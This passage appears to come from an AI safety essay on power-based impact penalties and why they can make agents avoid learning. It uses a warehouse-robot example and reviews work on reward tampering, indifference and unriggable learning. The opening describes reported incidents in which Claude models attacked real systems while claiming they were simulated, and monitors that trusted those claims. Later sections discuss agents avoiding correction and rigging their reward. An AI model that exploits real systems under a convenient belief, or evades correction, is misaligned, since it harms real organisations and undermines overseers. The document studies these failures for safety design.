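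At first, Anthropic said the models had believed the real systems were part of the simulation. In September 2026, after a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. Only some of the cases fit the original description. Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, recognized that its target was a real company and assumed the exercise allowed it to attack.

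The closest example is an internal research model that spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. Later it realized its mistake and stopped attacking at once. Until then, it had the power to harm real organizations but believed it could affect only a copy. The example is imperfect because Anthropic thinks the model interpreted the evidence in a way that favored carrying on. When researchers reran the model from earlier points, it usually kept attacking, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

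Claude Mythos 5 also said repeatedly that it was in a simulation, but what it believed is less clear. Anthropic showed individual pieces of evidence from the incident to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified evidence as real about 1% of the time.

More knowledge might not have helped much in this case. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from a point just before it committed to a harmful plan and added signs that the internet was real. The model then said its target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs, about as often as before. It gave up its original route only when a message stated outright that the system was on the public internet. So an agent's ignorance can cause harm, but removing it helps only if the agent acts on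 what it knows.

In these incidents, the models failed to recognize power they had, which is different from strategic ignorance. Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning and doesn't attribute it to a power penalty. The models could continue their task more easily because they believed the targets were simulated, while the robot leaves its label unread to avoid a penalty.

### What operators conclude from a low penalty

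After the incidents, Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that its surroundings were simulated. Anyone who judges an agent's power from the agent's own picture of its surroundings risks the same mistake.

The robot's fixed-belief power is the same with or without a label in front of it. An operator who sees only the penalty therefore can't tell whether the robot could open the door by reading the label or would have to guess.

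In 2018, one of the things Turner wanted was a measure that would let people be highly confident of an agent's maximum impact before they switched it on. He proved that an AUP agent never takes an action with a scaled penalty above 1, since the task is worth at most 1 and doing nothing incurs no penalty. But the proof uses the penalty the agent calculates with its own model. If the penalty for disabling the off-switch should be 1.9 but the agent calculates 0.002, the theorem doesn't rule the action out.

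A run of low penalties might also persuade operators to let the robot work near dangerous machinery, or to watch it less closely. They would then be putting it where it could have a large impact, which Turner assumed they would not do.

### Weak agents and capable agents

A weak agent in a closed warehouse is close to what Turner had in mind. It guesses badly, but its accidents can't spread far. Ignorance probably makes it somewhat safer, at least if its designers have covered the ventilation switch. But most of the safety comes from the closed warehouse, which would still protect people even if the agent read every label in the building. A weak agent may also plan too poorly to stay ignorant on purpose, in which case the penalty adds little to the ignorance it already had.

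A capable agent can have an excellent model of the world with one serious mistake in it. Anthropic's research model was skilled enough to break into real systems while believing they weren't real, so the reassurance about agents with terrible models didn't apply to it. The assumption that it would be kept away from the means of a large impact also failed, because its developers mistakenly thought they had done so. Such an agent can do more damage with power it doesn't know it has, and it will also notice sooner when learning a fact it has been avoiding becomes worth the penalty.

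Ignorance seems more valuable in a capable agent, which could do more with what it learned, but only if the ignorance lasts. The designer can make it last by keeping the storeroom code in a safe that the agent can't open, no matter how useful the code becomes. If she leaves the code on the wall and relies on the penalty, the agent will read it when it needs the storeroom badly enough.

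## Which designs would remove the reason to stay ignorant?

A designer could lower λ until the robot reads labels that help with its work, but that would weaken the penalty on everything else. Nayebi's design doesn't offer even this option, because limiting impact takes strict priority over the task. If the measure of impact counted reading the label as a change, no benefit to the delivery could make up for it. The designer could instead change how the penalty treats learning. Nobody appears to have tried this with a power penalty, but researchers have studied a similar problem in agents that learn what their own reward is.

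### An agent that would rather not ask

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, compare such an agent to a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. In their small grid world, the agent scores 10 points for reaching a pile of money if it is meant to be a banker, or 1 point for reaching a stethoscope if it is meant to be a doctor. It loses 0.1 points with each step. Asking either parent settles which goal counts, and until then the agent's score is an even mix of the two.

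In one test, both parents would always answer "doctor". The agent could have asked its father and fetched the stethoscope for a score of 0.7. Instead it learned to go straight to the money without asking, which scored 4.9 by its own scoring (half of 10, minus 0.1 for one step) but −0.1 by the correct goal.

The same flaw can make an agent ask pointless questions. When the mother would always say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent went to the mother first, because the money counted in full only after it heard her answer. The detour reduced its score from 9.9 to 9.5.

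Armstrong and colleagues define two conditions that rule out such behavior. Learning is unriggable if the agent's actions cannot change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. It is uninfluenceable if the reward depends only on facts about the world, which the agent can discover but not alter. If someone tells an agent to maximize the reward written on a note put in an envelope an hour ago, the learning is uninfluenceable. If the instruction refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the note itself. If it refers to what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, the learning is uninfluenceable again, since the agent learns nothing about that by writing a note.

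Unriggable learning can still go wrong. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides which color an agent plays at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that color wins. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded if the other color wins instead. Each reward is still 50% likely, but the agent now only has to lose the game to earn it.

### The same test for a power penalty

The warehouse robot already knows how it is scored, so these definitions don't apply to it directly. But we can similarly ask whether reading the label changes its average penalty. With fixed-belief power, it does. At λ = 0.6, the robot's expected penalty is 0 if it ignores the label and 0.3 if it reads it.

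The chess trick wouldn't work here. The penalty is simply subtracted, so if looking didn't change the average penalty, the robot would decide whether to look based only on how much the information would help with the task.

But a designer can't require that no action change the average penalty, because the penalty would then be constant and restrain nothing. She needs a penalty whose average changes when the robot picks up a key but not when it reads a label.

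### Measuring power with a different model

Designers could do this by calculating power with a separate model that the robot can't influence and that already identifies the right lever. The robot's measured power is then 1 both before and after it reads the label, so the label is worth its full 0.2 again.

Carey and colleagues' advice on social media feeds suggests how to build such a model. They propose training a click predictor on data in which each user saw only one post, so that its predictions leave out the effect of changed opinions. A designer could similarly train the power model on building plans or another robot's records, so that it never depends on where this robot chose to look.

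A model like this goes out of date. If builders add a door, the robot can gain access to a new wing without penalty. Updating the model from the robot's own observations would again give it a reason not to observe. The model also has to contain the solution to every puzzle the robot might solve. The penalty no longer restrains any learning, since a robot that has memorized every code in the building has the same measured power as one that knows none.

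A less demanding option is to keep the robot's own model but judge future power with the current version. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) analyse this idea for agents that might tamper with their reward function in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, and trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber. The agent uses its current reward function to evaluate every future it considers, so it can't raise its score by planning to rewrite that function.

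In one example, a faulty reward function rewards an agent for collecting rocks instead of diamonds, and visiting the user would correct it. An ordinary agent rewrites the function to reward both. An agent that uses its current function, and takes into account that a corrected function would change its later behavior, avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that uses its current function but ignores that effect doesn't avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

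Under this rule, the warehouse robot expects no penalty for reading the label, so it reads it. (It still has to use its future beliefs when it plans the delivery, or it would see no use for the label.)

Suppose that moving a certain crate would save the robot 0.03 on its delivery, but is also the first move in the hidden sequence that opens the loading bay. Once the robot has worked out the sequence, it will count the move as a gain in power, with a penalty of about 0.05, and leave the crate alone. Under its present model, the move brings no gain in power, so it now counts leaving the crate alone as a loss of 0.03. A robot that takes its later choices into account may therefore still refuse to think about the crates, much as the smoker refused to learn about his health.

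An agent that ignores how its later choices will change has no reason to stay ignorant. Everitt and colleagues prove more about this kind of agent than about one that takes those changes into account. Their result for the latter assumes that the reward function carries no information about how the world works, and a penalty calculated from a world model can hardly meet that condition.

The drawback is that the penalty may never apply to gaining knowledge. Before the robot learns a code, its model doesn't include the power the code would give it. Afterwards, under AUP's stepwise baseline, that power appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. The robot could therefore learn every code in the building without being penalized.

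### Counting what the robot could find out

Power with learning counted raised the threshold for λ from 0.4 to 2. It comes close to passing the test because reading then adds only what the robot gains by not waiting.

As with the covered label, most of the penalty then applies to gaining access to information. A robot that walked into an archive holding the codes to a hundred storerooms would incur much of the penalty for having those codes before it opened a folder. This seems reasonable, since people guard archives as well as the facts inside them. But the robot might also refuse to enter a room full of useful manuals. The method also doesn't cover a source the robot doesn't recognize, such as a label it has mistaken for a scratch.

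A designer could account for sources of power the robot hasn't recognized by specifying a standard search, such as reading every label within two meters. The penalty would depend on how much power the robot would have after that search, whether or not it searched. This resembles holding a company liable for what it should have known. That rule worked poorly where companies couldn't count on it to protect them if they did investigate.

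Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a similar construction. Their robot is meant to give wristbands to concertgoers who are old enough to drink, and later serves drinks to people wearing them. Because it is rewarded for serving people with wristbands, it gives one to everybody. They change the condition for the reward from "has a wristband" to "would have one if the robot had checked everyone's ID". The robot can't affect whether that is true. It also doesn't have to irritate the guests by checking everyone, because the checks in the new condition are hypothetical.

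With the standard search, the robot's measured power is 1 whether or not it reads the label. The robot can work this out in advance because it knows the label is accurate, even though it doesn't know which lever the label marks. If it doesn't recognize a source of information, someone else would have to estimate what the search would find there. A standard that is too demanding penalizes the robot for power it doesn't have, and one that is too lax lets it ignore a label three meters away. The robot could still avoid rooms where the search would find a lot.

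Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with their own remedy. Designers have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" a parent. If people can adjust the learning process while the agent is running, that process will almost certainly be riggable.

### Refunding the penalty for learning

The designer could instead leave the measure alone and pay back whatever part of the penalty comes from information. When the robot's belief changes from b to b′ and its physical situation stays the same, the refund is

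λ · (P(b′) − P(b))

When the robot reads the label at λ = 0.6, it gets back the full 0.3. Its score for reading and pulling the right lever is 1 − 0.3 + 0.3 = 1, compared with 0.8 for the long route, so the label is again worth 0.2. Picking up a key doesn't change the robot's beliefs about the building, so the robot gets nothing back for it.

The idea comes from utility indifference, a way of compensating an agent so that it doesn't care whether some event happens, such as its own shutdown. The compensation has to match what the agent expects to lose. Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that the calculation should use the agent's model of the world even if that model is wrong.

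The robot can also gain reward by learning if the penalty and the refund measure power differently. Suppose the penalty uses power with learning counted, so that reading a label is penalized by only 0.06, but the refund uses fixed-belief power and returns 0.3. The robot then gains 0.24 from every such label and has a reason to look for labels it doesn't need.

The refund also has to cover what the agent loses by reaching the shutdown button. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers an agent that, when shut down, receives the reward it would otherwise have expected from the moment it reached the button. The agent may still take a route that avoids the button, because this refund leaves out what it lost by getting there. The paper suggests refunding the reward the agent would have expected if it had avoided shutdown altogether.

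The covered label presents the same problem when the penalty counts learning. At λ = 0.6, the penalty is 0.24 for removing the cover and 0.06 for reading the label. If only the reading penalty is refunded, the robot still loses 0.24 by removing the cover, which is more than the 0.2 the label is worth, so it leaves the cover on. The refund should be based on a comparison with a robot that never approached the label.

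The design also has a loophole, because the robot can avoid the penalty by always leaving the information until last. Suppose the storeroom needs both a key and a code, and one auxiliary goal in ten depends on getting in. If the robot reads the code first, taking the key raises its power by 0.1 and brings a penalty of 0.06. If it takes the key first, the key adds almost nothing to its power. Reading the code then raises its power, but the designer refunds the penalty for that increase. The robot ends up with the same access either way.

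### Learning before the penalty starts

A simpler plan is to let the robot explore without a penalty and turn the penalty on later. Under AUP's stepwise baseline, the robot then incurs no penalty for what it has already learned.

If the penalty applies to the level of power, though, a robot that plans past the changeover may avoid learning even while learning carries no immediate penalty. Reading the label would raise its penalty by 0.3 on every later delivery, for a benefit of 0.2.

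Armstrong and O'Rourke's method for this kind of changeover gives the agent a single correction when its reward changes, equal to the most it could have expected under the old reward minus what it now expects under the new one. They prove that the agent will act before the change as if the old reward were going to last, and will pursue the new one afterwards. They also warn that the method is unstable, because the agent would lose nothing by deleting the correction, and suggest canceling slightly less than the full value of the new reward.

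The correction would make the robot explore freely, but also collect keys as if no penalty were coming. A designer would therefore want to run this phase in a simulation or a closed building. The correction also helps only with what the robot can learn there. When someone puts up a new label a month later, the robot has the same reason to ignore it as before.

### Penalizing actions that don't help the task

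Turner had a different worry in 2018, that an agent might take odd steps just to reduce its penalty, such as delaying an effect until the penalty no longer counted it. He proposed a check called intent verification. The agent compares the best task score it could still reach after an action with the best it could reach after doing nothing for a step. If the action doesn't improve on doing nothing, it gets a penalty of 1.01. The task can never be worth more than 1, so the agent won't take such an action.

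This would stop the robot from tearing off the label or muting the loudspeaker, because neither brings the crate closer to its destination. But it wouldn't make the robot read the label. Every step along the long route helps the delivery and so passes the check. Failing to look isn't an action that the check examines, and doing nothing is always exempt. The check also works only if delay makes the result somewhat worse. Otherwise, waiting a step would be as good as any useful action, and the robot could never move.

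Turner noticed that a plan made of large actions, such as "go to the store and buy food", could hide an odd step inside a useful action. For such plans he suggested restricting the agent to what it would do without a penalty, and having it stop when the impact became too great. This version does change what the robot does with the label. Without a penalty the robot would read it, so the long route is no longer allowed. The robot can either read, which scores 0.7 at λ = 0.6, or do nothing, which scores 0, so it reads.

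But the robot can't choose a gentler plan under this design. If λ is above 2, it does nothing, even though the long route is available and harmless. Turner also considered allowing plans that are nearly the best, but if 0.8 counts as nearly 1, the robot can take the long route again and ignore the label.

### Curiosity and restraint

Any remedy that stops penalizing knowledge also stops penalizing dangerous knowledge. The table shows how reading the label and reading the notice with the storeroom code each change the robot's score at λ = 0.6. The code is of no use in the delivery.

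| Design | Reading the label | Reading the storeroom code |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-belief power, no remedy | −0.1 | −0.06 |
| Power with learning counted | +0.14 | −0.006 |
| Fixed-belief power, half refund | +0.05 | −0.03 |
| Fixed-belief power, full refund | +0.2 | 0 |
| Full refund and intent verification | +0.2 | −1.01 |

With a full refund, the robot has no reason to leave the code alone. A half refund keeps some reluctance and lets the designer weight power from knowledge and power from keys differently, which she couldn't do when λ was her only control. It is equivalent to a weight of 0.3 on power from knowledge and 0.6 on power from keys.

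The last row looks best because the robot reads only what helps with its job. But intent verification judges usefulness by the task reward, and the power penalty exists because that reward might be wrong. If a mistake in the reward made the code to a chemical store useful, the robot would pass the check and get its refund.

The same source can also contain both useful and dangerous facts. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) distinguishes influence that helps an agent gain utility from influence that is only a side effect. A robot that opens a manual to find out which shelf is loose may learn the storeroom code as a side effect. Intent verification would let it open the manual if avoiding the shelf helped the delivery, and a full refund of the penalty would then cover the code too.

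A refund also doesn't stop the robot from getting its information in harmful ways. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent trying to learn its user's preferences might forcefully interrogate her. A designer who refunds the penalty for power gained from an answer should therefore still penalize the damage the robot does to get that answer.

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) gives some support to the idea that an agent with little influence could safely be allowed to learn more. The paper proves that all the information exchanged between an agent and its surroundings divides into plasticity, which is the agent's capacity to adapt to what it observes, and empowerment. It also proves that the two can be in tension, so less of one might leave room for more of the other. But the result is about amounts of information, and a small amount can matter a great deal. For example, the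 label gives the robot a single bit, and that bit doubles its chance of getting through the door.

The refund formula has the same limitation. It gives the same refund for learning a lever's label as for learning the code to a chemical store if each adds 0.5 to registered power. To treat them differently, the designer would have to specify which knowledge is dangerous, but she chose a general measure of power partly because she couldn't list everything that might go wrong.
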